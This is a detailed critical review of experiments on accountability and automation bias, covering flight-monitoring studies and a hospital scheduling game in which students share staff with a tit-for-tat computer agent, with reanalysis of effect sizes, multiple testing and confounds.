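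A likely explanation is that people attend to whatever they expect to be asked about. Checking a gauge takes a moment, and the aircraft may drift off its target in that time. A student who will have to justify her tracking therefore has good reason to watch the target and rely on the monitor for the gauges. A student who has to justify her speed can respond fastest by pressing the button as soon as the monitor prompts her. Both may feel as accountable as the other students, but their accountability gives them a reason to depend on the monitor. A student who has to justify her accuracy has a reason to check the gauges, because she can't defend pressing a reset button when every gauge was normal.

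Accountability for overall performance is less specific, since it also covers tracking and speed. It may work because students who don't know which part of their performance the interviewer will ask about have to be ready for questions on all of it. This resembles Tetlock's unknown audience, except that the students are uncertain about the subject of the questions rather than the interviewer's opinions.

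Wilkins considers it an open question whether accountability can direct people's effort towards a particular goal. He gives the example of a drone operator who cannot attend to navigation, reconnaissance and flight control at once. The flight experiment partly answers this question, because it made people accountable for different things and their errors differed. But a reduction in two groups and none in the others does not prove that the groups differ from one another, which would require comparing them directly. If accountability for accuracy lowered errors by an amount that was just statistically significant, and accountability for speed lowered them by slightly less, the two forms might be about equally effective.

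The definition of accountability is also a problem. In a passage that Wilkins quotes, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick describe accountability as a pressure to take in more information and combine it in more complicated ways. If accountability means this, accountable people pay more attention almost by definition. The experiment is more informative if accountability means only that the students expected to justify themselves, because they could then have responded differently, for instance by following the monitor so that they could blame it later.

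The experiment also complicates Skitka's view of commission errors. The engine story had suggested that people make them because they don't look. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that people make them partly because they ignore other information and partly because they believe the automated aid has better judgment. Accountability might correct these in different ways. It can make a student look at the gauges, but if she believes the monitor is more likely to be right, she may see the conflict and still follow the monitor, and she might even find that easier to defend.

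### Pilots who felt accountable

The same group had studied this question earlier in *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task* (Heers, Marchioro and colleagues, 1994), a one-page conference paper about a simplified flight simulation. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported in a second conference paper, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, that people in two populations were less prone to automation bias if they perceived themselves as accountable. In a third, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) described parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. In both experiments, people who perceived themselves as accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

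In a randomised experiment, chance decides who has to expect an interview, so the groups should be alike in other respects. The same can't be assumed when people are compared by how accountable they felt, because nobody assigned that feeling. The abstracts of the 1996 papers give results only for perceived accountability and don't mention how the assigned groups compared. In the fuller 1998 report of the pilot experiment, assigned accountability made no significant difference, and the researchers turned to perceived accountability only afterwards.

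An invented example shows how both results can occur together. Suppose that 12 of 24 pilots are careful by temperament. They always feel accountable, and each makes one error in four opportunities. The other 12 never feel accountable, and each makes three. A coin toss happens to put six careful pilots in the group told to expect an interview and six in the other group. Both groups then average two errors, so the announcement has no effect. But pilots who feel accountable still make fewer errors than those who don't. Making a pilot feel more accountable would not help in this example, because temperament determines both whether he feels accountable and how many errors he makes.

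Experience could have a similar effect. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites the pilot experiment for the finding that experienced pilots made more omission errors. If newer pilots were also more conscious that someone was assessing them, they would have reported more accountability and made fewer errors, even if feeling accountable did not affect how they flew. Causation could also run the other way, since a pilot who has just checked everything carefully may be more willing to call himself accountable than one who knows he missed something.

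Analyses chosen after the fact carry a further risk, because researchers can usually compare many questionnaire answers with performance. If they test 20 answers that are independent of one another and unrelated to the errors, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will show a statistically significant relationship. Accountability was an obvious thing to examine in this experiment, so the result is less suspect than one from an open-ended search, but a new experiment would still have to confirm it.

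Accountability may still help pilots. Airline pilots routinely have to explain their actions to colleagues, examiners and investigators, and they may bring that expectation into the simulator, so that announcing another interview adds little. In that case, both groups would have felt accountable, and feeling accountable might matter even though the announcement did not. The experiment may also have been too small, or its results too variable, to detect a moderate effect of the announcement. A better experiment would ask pilots before the flight how accountable they felt, and check whether the announcement had changed this.

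When the pilots in the experiment described how they had made their decisions, they often "remembered" signs of trouble that had not been there but that they would have expected to see. For example, a pilot who shut down a healthy engine might sincerely say that a temperature gauge had confirmed the fire. An examiner without a recording of the instruments would hear a plausible account of a check that never took place. Process accountability assumes that people can report how they reached a decision, and this result is some evidence that they can't always do so.

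### A less reliable aid

The other experiment Wilkins found is reported in Shah and Bliss (2017), *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*. Fifty-two undergraduates searched scenes in a simulated combat task with an automated aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Mistakes in this kind of work include firing on one's own side and failing to recognise an enemy. Students with the 60 percent aid made more identification errors than those with the 80 percent aid, but there was no such difference among accountable students.

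Shah and Bliss suggest that accountability can protect people from an unreliable aid. It would make sense for accountability to matter more when the aid is often wrong, because a careful person then has more mistakes to catch. But the difference between the two aids could have disappeared for another reason. Accountability may have reduced students' errors with the worse aid, as Shah and Bliss believe, or it may have increased their errors with the better one, perhaps because they second-guessed it when it was right. The abstract doesn't give the average number of errors in all four groups, which readers would need to distinguish these explanations.

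The groups were also small. If Shah and Bliss divided the students evenly, there were 13 in each combination of reliability and accountability. With groups of that size, a difference between two of them has to reach a *d* of about 0.8 to be statistically significant. Shah and Bliss could therefore have missed a medium-sized difference between two groups of accountable students. To show that accountability changed the effect of reliability, they would have needed the gap between the aids to differ by about 1.1 standard deviations between accountable students and the others.

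In the flight simulation, Skitka's students could settle any disagreement with the aid by looking at a gauge that was always right. In a visual search, a student who doubts the aid has only her own eyesight and judgment, which can also be wrong. Her extra effort helps only if she is right more often than the aid in the cases where she overrules it. That is easier with an aid that is right 60 percent of the time than with one that is right 94 percent of the time.

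### How large the effect might be

Wilkins cites the two experiments he found as evidence that accountability reduces errors and improves performance when people supervise automation, and he based his hospital experiment partly on them. He leaves out the experiment with pilots, which is the only one of the three with professionals and the only one in which assigned accountability had no significant effect. Two of the three also come from largely the same researchers, so they are not fully independent evidence. The 1996 and 2000 papers may also report on some of the same students.

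The abstracts of these experiments do not give the group means, standard deviations or test statistics needed to calculate *d*, so one cannot tell whether accountability worked better in one experiment than in another. The values of 1.5 for omission errors and 0.5 for total performance come from the baseline experiment and measure the monitor's effect on students who were not accountable to anyone. The value of 0.75 measures the effect of training about errors, so none of these values estimates the effect of accountability.

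From the baseline experiment, we can roughly estimate how much accountability could help in a task like Skitka's. The students with the monitor mishandled 6.36 of 100 events because they missed what it did not report or did what it wrongly told them to do. If accountability halved these errors, they would handle about 3.2 more events correctly. But checking takes time, and the monitor was right about most events. If the extra checking made students fail on 4 percent of the routine events they had been getting right, it would cancel the whole gain.

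## The hospital scheduling experiment: sharing and scores

Wilkins tested accountability in students who traded with a machine, whereas participants in the flight experiments only watched one. He wanted to know whether expecting an interview would change how the students played, and whether the two hospitals would treat more patients in total as a result.

### How the game works

Each of the two hospitals has six treatment rooms. Patients arrive in a waiting room, and the student assigns each patient to a free room with the staff they need. Type A patients need a doctor and a nurse for 45 seconds, and type B patients need a surgeon and a nurse for 60 seconds. A hospital scores one point for every patient it treats, and the goal is to treat as many patients as possible.

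A "Give Resource" button sends a doctor, nurse or surgeon to the agent's hospital. The student has no button for requesting staff or calling them back, and the agent may or may not send any in return. The agent plays tit for tat, sharing with the student about as freely as the student shares with it. The student can see the agent's score and available staff, but coloured squares show only roughly how many patients of each type are in its queue. Green means one or two, yellow three or four, and red five or six.

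Many patients arrive at one hospital while few arrive at the other, and the two switch every four minutes. The main game lasts 16 minutes and follows two practice rounds of two minutes each. At the start, the student's waiting room is emptier than the agent's, so she has staff to spare. To treat as many patients as possible across both hospitals, she should send her spare staff over early and hope for help when her own rush comes. Even a selfish student has some reason to send staff, since the agent reciprocates, but she would keep anyone she might soon need.

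### Where the game came from

Chiou built the game for her doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, described in *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience* (2016), and later supervised Wilkins's thesis. She asked whether people cooperate with machines that cooperate with them, whereas researchers had mostly asked whether people rely on machines that work well. She drew on social exchange theory, which covers relationships where each side controls something the other values. In a negotiated exchange, neither side gets anything until both agree to the deal. In a reciprocal exchange, each side gives when it chooses, with no guarantee of a return. Earlier research had found that people come to trust each other more through reciprocal exchange, probably because giving without a guarantee shows goodwill.

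*Cooperation in Human-Agent Systems to Support Resilience* (Chiou and Lee, 2016) reports the first two experiments, which had 36 participants each. They used negotiated exchange, in which each side could ask the other for staff and refuse the other's requests. A generous agent always agreed when it had one or two patients waiting, three-quarters of the time when it had three or four, and half the time when it had five or six. A stingier agent agreed half the time, a quarter of the time and never at the same three levels. With the generous agent, people agreed to more requests and the two hospitals together treated more patients. But people were still less generous than the agent. In the first experiment, they accepted about 36 percent of its requests, while it accepted 54 percent of theirs. They also tended to ask for help too late when their own hospital became busy.

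Chiou then replaced the request button with a button for giving and ran the new version with 50 people. One agent checked which staff the participant had run out of and sent exactly those, if it had them. The other gave less readily and sent whichever staff were free. Joint scores with the two agents hardly differed (p = 0.81). Participants gave the second agent 13 to 18 percent more staff than they received from it, compared with 5 to 6 percent more for the first, but this extra giving did not increase the number of patients treated. Part of it was participants returning staff they could not use. In general, participants gave freely without paying much attention to which staff the agent needed.

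Chiou concluded that the number of patients treated may be a poor measure of cooperation. She calculated that two fast and lucky schedulers who shared no staff could together treat 37 patients in her eight-minute game, and many pairs who did share treated no more than that. The number of staff given away is also a flawed measure, because a nurse who arrives during a rush counts the same as one who arrives when the agent has nothing for her to do.

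Wilkins kept the giving button but doubled the length of the game and changed the agent. Chiou's agents gave according to their own queue and the participant's shortages, regardless of how the participant had treated them, whereas Wilkins's agent responded to how much it received. Wilkins doesn't say how many staff each hospital had at the start, but it must have been more than the three nurses each had in Chiou's first version. Six nurses working for 16 minutes without a break could treat at most 128 patients, even if every patient took only 45 seconds, and Wilkins's pairs averaged more than 135.

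### One experiment, two publications

Wilkins's 2019 thesis and the article León and colleagues published online in October 2020 almost certainly describe the same experiment. Wilkins and Chiou are two of the article's three authors. Both publications report on 40 people who managed resources alongside a computer agent, half of whom expected to justify their strategy, and both use the same measures and find the same pattern of results. The article's main addition is decision time, which Wilkins says he did not analyse, but which researchers could have worked out afterwards from the computer's records. The link is an inference, because the article's abstract doesn't mention the thesis, but it is very unlikely that the same laboratory ran the experiment again with the same number of people and got the same results.

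The article is therefore not a replication, and these 40 people count only once as evidence on accountability and sharing with machines. The article calls the agent an AI, whereas the thesis mostly calls it a computer agent or automation. The agent follows a simple rule about returning favours.

### What the accountable students did

Wilkins recruited 41 students and dropped one from the accountable group because the computer failed to record the agent's score, which left 20 in each group. He predicted that the accountable students would give away more staff and that all three scores would be higher.

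| Measure | Accountable: mean (SD) | Comparison: mean (SD) | Difference (95% interval) | *d* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff given to the agent | 13.9 (3.46) | 9.25 (5.33) | 4.65 (1.8 to 7.5) | 1.035 | 0.002 |
| Agent's score | 57.95 (4.08) | 53.2 (6.81) | 4.75 (1.1 to 8.4) | 0.846 | 0.012 |
| Student's own score | 79.6 (3.84) | 82.6 (1.57) | −3.0 (−4.9 to −1.1) | −1.022 | 0.003 |
| Joint score | 137.55 (4.84) | 135.8 (6.43) | 1.75 (−1.9 to 5.4) | 0.308 | 0.337 |

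Wilkins gives the means, standard deviations, *d* and *p*, and the intervals follow from his figures.

The accountable students gave away about 50% more staff than the comparison group. The agent's hospital treated more patients and their own treated fewer. This fits the idea that students assumed an expert would approve of generosity, but not the idea that they would favour their own hospital to have a good result to show.

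The two standard deviations for staff given differ, so the pooled value lies between them:

*s* = √[(3.46² + 5.33²) / 2] = √20.19 ≈ 4.49

*d* = (13.9 − 9.25) / 4.49 ≈ 1.035

A common approximation for the standard error of *d*, which measures how much *d* would vary between repetitions of the experiment, is

SE = √[(n₁ + n₂) / (n₁n₂) + *d*² / (2(n₁ + n₂))] = √[40/400 + 1.07/80] ≈ 0.34

The 95 percent confidence interval is therefore 1.035 ± 1.96 × 0.34, or about 0.4 to 1.7. At the lower end, accountability has a small to medium effect that might go unnoticed in an ordinary workplace. At the upper end, the average accountable student gives more than about 95 percent of the comparison group do. The experiment provides fairly good evidence that the groups behaved differently, but little evidence about how large the difference is.

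The estimate is also more likely to be too high than too low. With 20 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if *d* is at least about 0.64. If the true effect were 0.5, an experiment of this size would miss it about two times in three and overestimate it the rest of the time. Wilkins did not calculate in advance how many participants he needed, because he thought the experiment was too novel to base the calculation on earlier ones. He acknowledges that the sample was small.

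### Did the two hospitals do better together?

If accountability is supposed to improve how a person and a machine perform together, the joint score is the most important of the four measures. The accountable pairs treated 1.75 more patients, an improvement of 1.3 percent. The standard error of this difference is

√(4.84²/20 + 6.43²/20) ≈ 1.80

Multiplying this by 2.03, the value for groups of this size and spread, gives a margin of about 3.65 patients. The interval runs from 1.9 fewer patients to 5.4 more, which is about a 1.4 percent loss to about a 4 percent gain, or a *d* of about −0.3 to 0.9.

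These data are compatible with accountability causing a small loss in joint performance, no change or a fairly useful gain, so they do not show that it had no effect. If the true *d* is 0.31, an experiment with 20 people per group has only about a one in six chance of detecting the effect, and an 80 percent chance would require roughly 165 per group. The data do make a large improvement unlikely. We can be fairly confident that, at least in this game, announcing interviews would not help the two hospitals treat 10 percent more patients.

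Wilkins concludes that his data support his hypothesis more than they contradict it, and that accountability significantly affected the performance of the human-automation system. He did find significant differences in the student's score and the agent's score, but they went in opposite directions. A higher score for the agent improves the system's performance only if the student's hospital loses less than the agent gains. León and colleagues conclude more cautiously that accountability pressures can influence how people exchange resources with a machine, which the data support. But their abstract lists joint scores among the measures and reports only that the students did worse and their partners did better.

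The students' task was also ambiguous, because "treat as many patients as possible" could refer to one hospital or both. In Chiou's first experiments, participants who asked whether the goal included cooperating with the agent were only told the goal again, although a graph after each round showed them the combined total. If Wilkins's accountable students thought the goal covered both hospitals and the others thought it covered only their own, the two groups could have tried equally hard to follow the instructions but read them differently. A clearer sentence on a slide might then have had the same effect as the interview.

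### Eleven tests

Wilkins compared the groups on 11 measures: the four in the table, one question about preparedness and six ratings of workload. He used a *p*-value of 0.05 as the threshold for each. If accountability had no effect and the measures were independent, there would be a 43 percent chance of at least one significant result.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The new threshold is 0.05 / 11, or about 0.0045. The results for the number of staff given (p = 0.002) and the student's own score (p = 0.003) are still significant, but the result for the agent's score (p = 0.012) is not. The other eight results were not significant before the correction.

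This correction is strict, because it aims to avoid even one false positive among all 11 results. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the third smallest, which belongs to the agent's score, with 3 × 0.05 / 11, or about 0.0136. The agent's score passes this test. It also narrowly passes the Bonferroni correction if that is applied only to the four game measures, which gives a threshold of 0.0125. It is reasonable to conclude that the evidence for more sharing and a lower own score holds up, while the evidence for a higher agent's score depends on which correction one uses and how many results it covers.

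These methods also treat the agent's score as a separate finding, although the rules of the game tie it to how many staff the student gives away. If students did give more, we would expect the agent to treat more patients. The three significant results therefore do not amount to three separate pieces of evidence that accountability works.

### How much of this follows from the rules?

Staff who move to the agent's hospital can treat patients there but not at the student's, so sharing explains part of the change in scores, whatever made the students share. Wilkins takes the agent's higher scores to mean that accountable students were more engaged with the system as a whole, and the students' own lower scores as a further sign that they were unselfish. But the scores would probably move in the same directions if students gave staff away at random or by clicking the wrong button.

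Dividing the differences in scores by the difference in the number of staff given away produces a rough rate. For each additional member of staff given away, the student's hospital treated about 0.65 fewer patients and the agent's treated about one more. A nurse who is busy for a full four minutes can help treat four or five patients, so a loss of 0.65 is small. The students seem to have given away mostly people they did not need at the time, or to have received someone else soon afterwards. This suggests that sharing did not just move patients from one score to the other. But the rate has a wide margin of error, and it is valid only if sharing alone caused the differences in scores.

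The standard deviations give some reason to doubt that assumption. The number of staff given away varied less among accountable students than in the comparison group (3.46 against 5.33). If this number alone determined the students' own scores, one would expect those to vary less as well, but they varied much more (3.84 against 1.57). Perhaps each further gift lowers the giver's score more than the one before, or perhaps some students gave at good moments and others at bad ones. Some accountable students may also have played more slowly, as Wilkins himself suggests. León and colleagues later found that the accountable students took longer to decide. Slow play could even increase sharing, since a student who hesitates has more idle staff to give away.

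The comparison group's scores are so similar that most of these students may have been close to the maximum their hospital could achieve. If so, the accountable students could hardly have done better on this measure, however hard they tried. This similarity also affects the effect size, because dividing the difference of three patients by the comparison group's standard deviation instead of the pooled one changes *d* from −1.0 to −1.9. The raw difference is probably more useful: the accountable students treated three fewer patients out of about 80.

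The agent's tit-for-tat rule also makes the difference in gifts harder to interpret. Suppose an accountable student gives away one more nurse than she otherwise would have. The agent becomes more generous in response and sends her a surgeon. She has no use for a surgeon then, so she sends him back. This counts as two gifts, although she made only one additional decision to be generous. The loop can repeat, so a small difference in how students begin could become a large difference in the total. The agent followed the same rule for everyone, so it was more generous to the group that gave more. Some of the 4.65 extra gifts may reflect how people respond to a more generous partner.

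Using an agent like Chiou's would help, because it gives according to the two hospitals' needs, regardless of how generous the participant has been. So would reporting separately how much participants gave before the agent had given them anything, because those gifts cannot be repayments.

### The story about the hard drive

Wilkins attributes the results to accountability, but they might have been the same if he had never mentioned an interview and had only told one group that the computer couldn't save data because its hard drive was broken.

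The story could plausibly have reduced sharing in two ways. A student who believes that nobody will ever see what she does has less reason to care whether she looks selfish. She may also conclude that the session is useless for research and decide to enjoy herself, which in this game probably means trying to get a high score. The comparison group's behaviour fits this account well, since they kept more staff and nearly all had high scores of their own. If the account is right, the accountable students may have played much as anyone would, and the group that heard the story was the unusual one.

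Some students may also have doubted the story, since they still had to complete three questionnaires after a game that was supposedly not being recorded. Wilkins does not report asking whether they believed him. Disbelief would have made the two groups more alike, so it can't easily explain why they differed.

Wilkins does not discuss this problem as an objection to his main result, though he uses the story as a possible explanation for another finding. The comparison group felt slightly more prepared to justify their decisions than the accountable group did, and he suggests this may be because they thought no data existed that could contradict them. If students were thinking about the missing record when they filled in the questionnaire, they may well have been thinking about it when they decided whether to give away a nurse.

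Wilkins does answer the objection about priming, in which mentioning something can influence people's behaviour without their thinking about it. Telling students about an interview might have put them in a cooperative frame of mind. He replies that he was careful not to indicate how either group should act, and that their behaviour therefore resulted from accountability alone. He adds that a longer experiment could settle the matter, and cites research in which priming had less influence on healthy people four days later.

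This reply is only partly convincing. The slide did not tell anyone to share, but it told students that they would have to justify their "strategies", and most of the work in this game is routine. The student puts patients in rooms with the staff they need. Deciding which patients to give to the agent, and when, is the most strategic part. A student who wondered what the expert would ask about would probably think of the button for giving patients to the agent, and she might worry that she would have nothing to say if she never used it. If so, accountability made people share more because they expected to be asked about sharing, much as students in the flight simulation made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy.

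The participants may also have been unusually good at guessing what the expert would approve of. Wilkins recruited them through a subject pool for human systems engineering, which studies how people and machines work together, and some of them had presumably heard in class that such cooperation is desirable. Accounting students might instead have guessed that the expert would want a well-run hospital with a high score.

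Finally, the person running a session must have known which group the student was in, because he had to tell the story and put the unplugged drive on the desk. Wilkins did not supervise the play closely, and the computer did the scoring, so his expectations had little chance to influence the results. A colleague who didn't know the experiment's purpose could have removed the doubt by running the sessions from sealed instructions.

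### Groups that would separate the causes

A better experiment would change one thing at a time. Five groups would be enough to separate the most likely causes:

| Group | What students hear about the record | What they hear about the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded | The computer is saving nothing | Nothing |
| Recorded | The computer is saving every move | Nothing |
| Reviewed | The computer is saving every move | An expert will study their play but will not meet them |
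| Unrelated interview | The computer is saving every move | An expert will ask them whether the training slides were clear |
| Strategy interview | The computer is saving every move | An expert will ask them to justify their strategies |

If the recorded group shares more than the unrecorded group, the hard-drive explanation accounts for at least part of Wilkins's result. If the reviewed group shares even more than the recorded group, people are responding to the prospect that someone will judge them, even if they don't have to explain anything. The most important comparison is between the two groups that expect an interview with an expert at the end, because only one of them has to justify how it played. If these two groups share equally, having to justify decisions probably doesn't affect how much people share.

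An experimenter could add a group that expects the strategy interview but believes that the computer is saving nothing. These students would expect to explain themselves to someone who could not check what they said. If they still shared as much as students who expected both an interview and a record, the record would seem unimportant. If they shared less, this would suggest that the effect of accountability depends partly on the risk that a record could contradict them.

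The experimenter could test whether students are guessing at the expert's preferences by dividing the strategy-interview group. Half would hear that the expert specialises in running a single hospital efficiently, and half that she specialises in cooperation between hospitals. If the second half gave away more staff, students would be adapting to their audience. If both halves gave away more than the recorded group, and by about the same amount, having to give reasons would matter more than the expert's likely opinion.

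Such an experiment would need many more students. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a *d* of 1.0 between two groups, a researcher needs about 17 people in each, which is close to what Wilkins had. But if the missing record and the interview each contributed a *d* of 0.5 to the effect he found, she would need about 64 people per group, or 320 for the five groups in the table. She should also state in advance that the joint score is the main outcome, and tell everyone plainly whether the agent's patients count.

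## Attention, effort and decision time in the hospital scheduling studies

The accountable students in the hospital game gave away about 50% more staff than the comparison group. Wilkins takes this as a sign that they were more engaged with the whole system and more selfless. But a student may send a nurse because she has noticed that the agent's waiting room is full, or because sending nurses seems decent regardless of who is waiting. The experiment therefore provides fairly good evidence of generosity but much weaker evidence of engagement.

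One problem is that Wilkins counts almost any result as engagement, though each of his explanations is reasonable on its own. He predicted that engaged students would score higher in their own hospitals, but when they scored lower, he argued that they had put the agent's needs first. He also predicted that they would report a heavier workload, but when most of their ratings were lower, he suggested that they had less to manage because they had shared more.

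"Engaged" can mean at least three things here. A student may feel she is working hard, take longer over her decisions, or attend to both hospitals instead of only her own. The workload questionnaire measured how hard students felt they were working, and the computer recorded how long they took. Nobody directly measured attention to both hospitals. The number of staff given away is a poor substitute, because a generous student can give away many staff without ever looking at the agent's queue.

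### How hard the game felt

After the game, the students filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. Wilkins used a scale from 0 to 7 and expected the accountable students to give higher ratings on all six items.

| Rating | Accountable: mean (SD) | Comparison: mean (SD) | Difference (95% interval) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 3.85 (1.27) | 3.75 (1.68) | 0.10 (−0.9 to 1.1) | 0.83 |
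| Physical demand | 1.35 (1.27) | 1.95 (2.19) | −0.60 (−1.8 to 0.6) | 0.30 |
| Time pressure | 3.25 (1.45) | 3.45 (1.47) | −0.20 (−1.1 to 0.7) | 0.67 |
| Own performance | 5.35 (1.57) | 5.80 (0.89) | −0.45 (−1.3 to 0.4) | 0.27 |
| Effort | 3.10 (1.33) | 3.40 (1.82) | −0.30 (−1.3 to 0.7) | 0.56 |
| Frustration | 1.80 (1.51) | 1.45 (1.54) | 0.35 (−0.6 to 1.3) | 0.47 |

The intervals are calculated from Wilkins's means and standard deviations. None of the differences is significant, and four of the six are in the opposite direction to his prediction. León and colleagues, almost certainly writing about the same students, say that the two groups reported similar workload. That claim is slightly too strong, because the accountable students may have found the game as much as a full point more mentally demanding, or nearly a point less.

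Even a more precise result would be hard to interpret, because lending nurses leaves a student with fewer to place. The extra thought about lending and the lighter routine work could cancel out. Each rating also covers the whole 16 minutes, in which busy and quiet periods alternated.

The performance ratings offer a small clue about what the students were trying to achieve. The questionnaire asked how successful they had been in reaching the goals set by the experimenter or themselves. Students could see their own score and the agent's as they played. The accountable students finished about 22 patients ahead of the agent on average, and the others about 29 ahead. If students judged themselves by their lead, the accountable ones had reason to give lower ratings. They had no such reason if their goal was the combined total, which was slightly higher in their group. Wilkins thinks that accountability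 may have lowered their confidence, which would also explain lower ratings. The interval for the difference in ratings includes zero, so there may be no real difference to explain.

People are unreliable judges of their own attention when they work with machines. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), an experiment from the Technical University of Berlin, tested for social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share a task. According to The Psychologist, participants who worked with a robot searched for defects less attentively than those who worked alone, although they believed they had taken responsibility for the task. The researchers suspect that these participants looked at the information without really processing it. In an experiment described by PsyPost in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents* (2026), participants had to stop a growing circle before they lost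 points. When an artificial partner could also stop it, they said they felt less in control than when they were alone, but an indirect measure suggested that they felt more in control. Even if accountability had raised the students' effort ratings, that wouldn't show that they had watched the agent's hospital more closely.

The Berlin researchers also note, in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, that loafing is hard to reproduce in a laboratory because participants know someone is watching them. Wilkins's story about the broken hard drive may have made his comparison group feel less watched. But these students didn't obviously loaf. They reported slightly more effort than the accountable students and treated more patients in their own hospitals. If they neglected anything, it was the agent's hospital, which they may not have thought was their job.

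### The paper behind the workload prediction

Wilkins based his expectation of a heavier workload partly on a 2018 manuscript that he cites as unpublished work by Salehi and Chiou. Its working title mentions social accountability, social loafing, cooperation and performance in "interactive control", Wilkins's term for lateral control. "Human-Agent Interactions: Does Accountability Matter in Interactive Control Automation?", by Pouria Salehi, Chiou and Wilkins himself, is probably the published version. It appeared in the 2018 proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, about five months before his committee approved the thesis, but he leaves it out of his count of published work on accountability and automation.

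He cites the manuscript for the idea that accountable people are more actively engaged and exert more mental effort, and therefore report a greater workload on many of the six scales. He gives none of its figures, so readers of the thesis can't tell how strongly the earlier work supports this. His own data do not support it, and the closest they come is a difference of a tenth of a point in mental demand and about a third of a point in frustration. Even if the earlier students did report a greater workload, the two results need not conflict, because such a small experiment could easily miss a modest difference.

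### Did the question about preparedness measure accountability?

Wilkins asked all the students how prepared they were to justify their decisions and actions in the game to an interviewer. He had predicted that the accountable students would give higher ratings, but on a seven-point scale they averaged 5.55 (SD 1.19) and the comparison group 5.95 (SD 1.28). The difference (accountable minus comparison) of −0.4 is not significant (*p* = 0.31), with an interval from about −1.2 to 0.4. Besides the missing record, which left nothing to contradict the comparison group, he suggests that the pressure of accountability may have lowered the accountable students' confidence.

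A manipulation check is useful only if its result depends on whether the manipulation worked. Expecting an expert's questions could make some students feel more prepared and others less, and these effects could cancel out across a group. Students who click past the slide without reading it should also feel about as prepared as anyone else. Finding no difference therefore doesn't show whether the manipulation worked.

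The two groups were in effect answering different questions, too. The accountable students thought the interview was minutes away. The comparison group first learned of an interviewer from the question itself, so they were rating themselves for an imaginary conversation with someone who might be quite friendly. Both averages are also fairly close to the top of the scale, which left limited room for accountability to raise them.

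The problem seems to start with the definition of accountability. Wilkins follows Bivins, a writer on public relations ethics, in treating it as readiness to explain oneself. But a clerk who keeps careful notes is ready to explain her rota even if nobody will ask, and a student who hasn't revised for an oral exam expects questions but isn't ready for them. Students learned from the slide that they would be questioned, but the question they answered measured whether they felt ready.

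Wilkins would have learned more by holding the interview. He could have asked students in both groups why they sent a particular nurse at a particular moment, and compared their answers with the computer's record. Students who had kept track should have been able to describe correctly what was happening in both hospitals at the time.

### What longer decisions can mean

León and colleagues found that accountable students took longer to make decisions, which is the best evidence, apart from the sharing itself, that they were more engaged. The delay may also have lowered their scores, as Wilkins suspected.

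An extra half-second of hesitation per patient would be enough to explain the whole loss in the accountable students' own scores, if their speed was what limited them. The average comparison student treated 82.6 patients in 16 minutes, or one every 11.6 seconds, while the average accountable student treated one every 12.1 seconds. Putting a patient and two staff in a room takes six clicks, so treating 82.6 patients takes about 500 clicks, or one every two seconds. Speed probably wasn't the limit in quiet periods, because the students had to wait for patients to arrive.

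Generosity could also lengthen decision times. If a researcher measures the time between actions, a student who has just lent a nurse will look slow while waiting for another to become free. Lending may also take more thought than filling a room, so a group that lends more would have a longer average even if it spent no more time on either kind of decision. This second effect should be small, because loans made up only about 5 percent of the accountable students' decisions. To measure deliberation, researchers should start timing when a student has a real choice, such as when a nurse is free and both hospitals have a patient for her.

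Extra time can improve decisions. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), people with more time were more likely to reject an AI system's answer when they had reason to think a different answer was correct. The researchers therefore propose giving people more time when the system is less confident. In that work the researchers set the time, whereas in the hospital game any extra time students took left less for their patients. An extra two seconds might be more useful for deciding whether to lend the last surgeon than for putting an ordinary patient in an empty room. Average decision time doesn't show whether students spent the extra time on the decisions that needed it.

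### Why accountable students may have shared more

Perhaps the interview made students watch both hospitals. They would then notice more of the agent's shortages, send more staff and take longer because they had two panels to read. This explanation fits the sharing and the decision times, but the joint score gives it little support. Well-timed help should have raised the total, and a gain of 1.75 patients could easily be chance. The explanation could still be right, because the coloured squares showed only roughly how many patients the agent had waiting, so closer watching might not have helped much.

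Chiou distinguishes coordination (managing how two parties' tasks depend on each other) from cooperation (a willingness to work towards a shared goal at some risk to oneself). Attention should improve coordination, while generosity is closer to cooperation. In her own experiment, participants gave timelier help to the more cooperative agent, even though they gave relatively more help to the other one. She also recorded how many of the staff were put to use immediately.

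The same records could help to separate attention from generosity in the accountability experiment. Suppose two accountable students each send 14 staff. One sends 12 while the agent is short of exactly those people and 2 while it isn't, and the other sends 7 at each time. Their totals are identical, but only one of them seems to be following the agent's needs. A researcher could fit a simple model to each group:

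gifts per minute = *a* + *b* × the agent's shortage

Here *a* is how much students give when the agent has all the workers it needs, and *b* is how much more they give for each worker it lacks. Accountability should raise *a* if it makes students more generous regardless of need, and *b* if it makes them more attentive.

Students may instead have wanted to look cooperative. This would explain the extra gifts and the lower own scores even if students tried no harder and the joint score did not improve. It explains the longer decision times only if students stopped to consider how each choice would sound. A student who wanted to impress an expert might also have tried for a high score of her own, but she may have thought that looking good was worth losing three patients out of 80. Of the explanations considered here, this one seems to need the fewest extra assumptions to account for the sharing,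 though that is far from proof.

The quickest treatment takes 45 seconds, so a nurse who reaches the agent with less time than that left in the game cannot help to finish treating anyone new. If accountable students sent more staff in those last seconds than the others did, they were probably giving for the sake of appearances or out of habit. In a separate experiment, researchers could tell some students that the expert would see the final scores but not the transfers. If those students gave less than students whose transfers the expert would see, that would be stronger evidence of giving for the sake of appearances.

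Self-presentation could also include trying to avoid blame. *The buck stops there*, an experiment on software agents that make travel arrangements, found that people who perceived more accountability were more willing to delegate the decision, contrary to the researchers' expectations. They may have seen delegation as a way to shift the blame. A student who sends staff away similarly has fewer decisions to answer for, although lending a nurse isn't the same as letting the agent run her hospital. Asking students whose fault it would be if patients went untreated might show whether they sent staff away to avoid blame.

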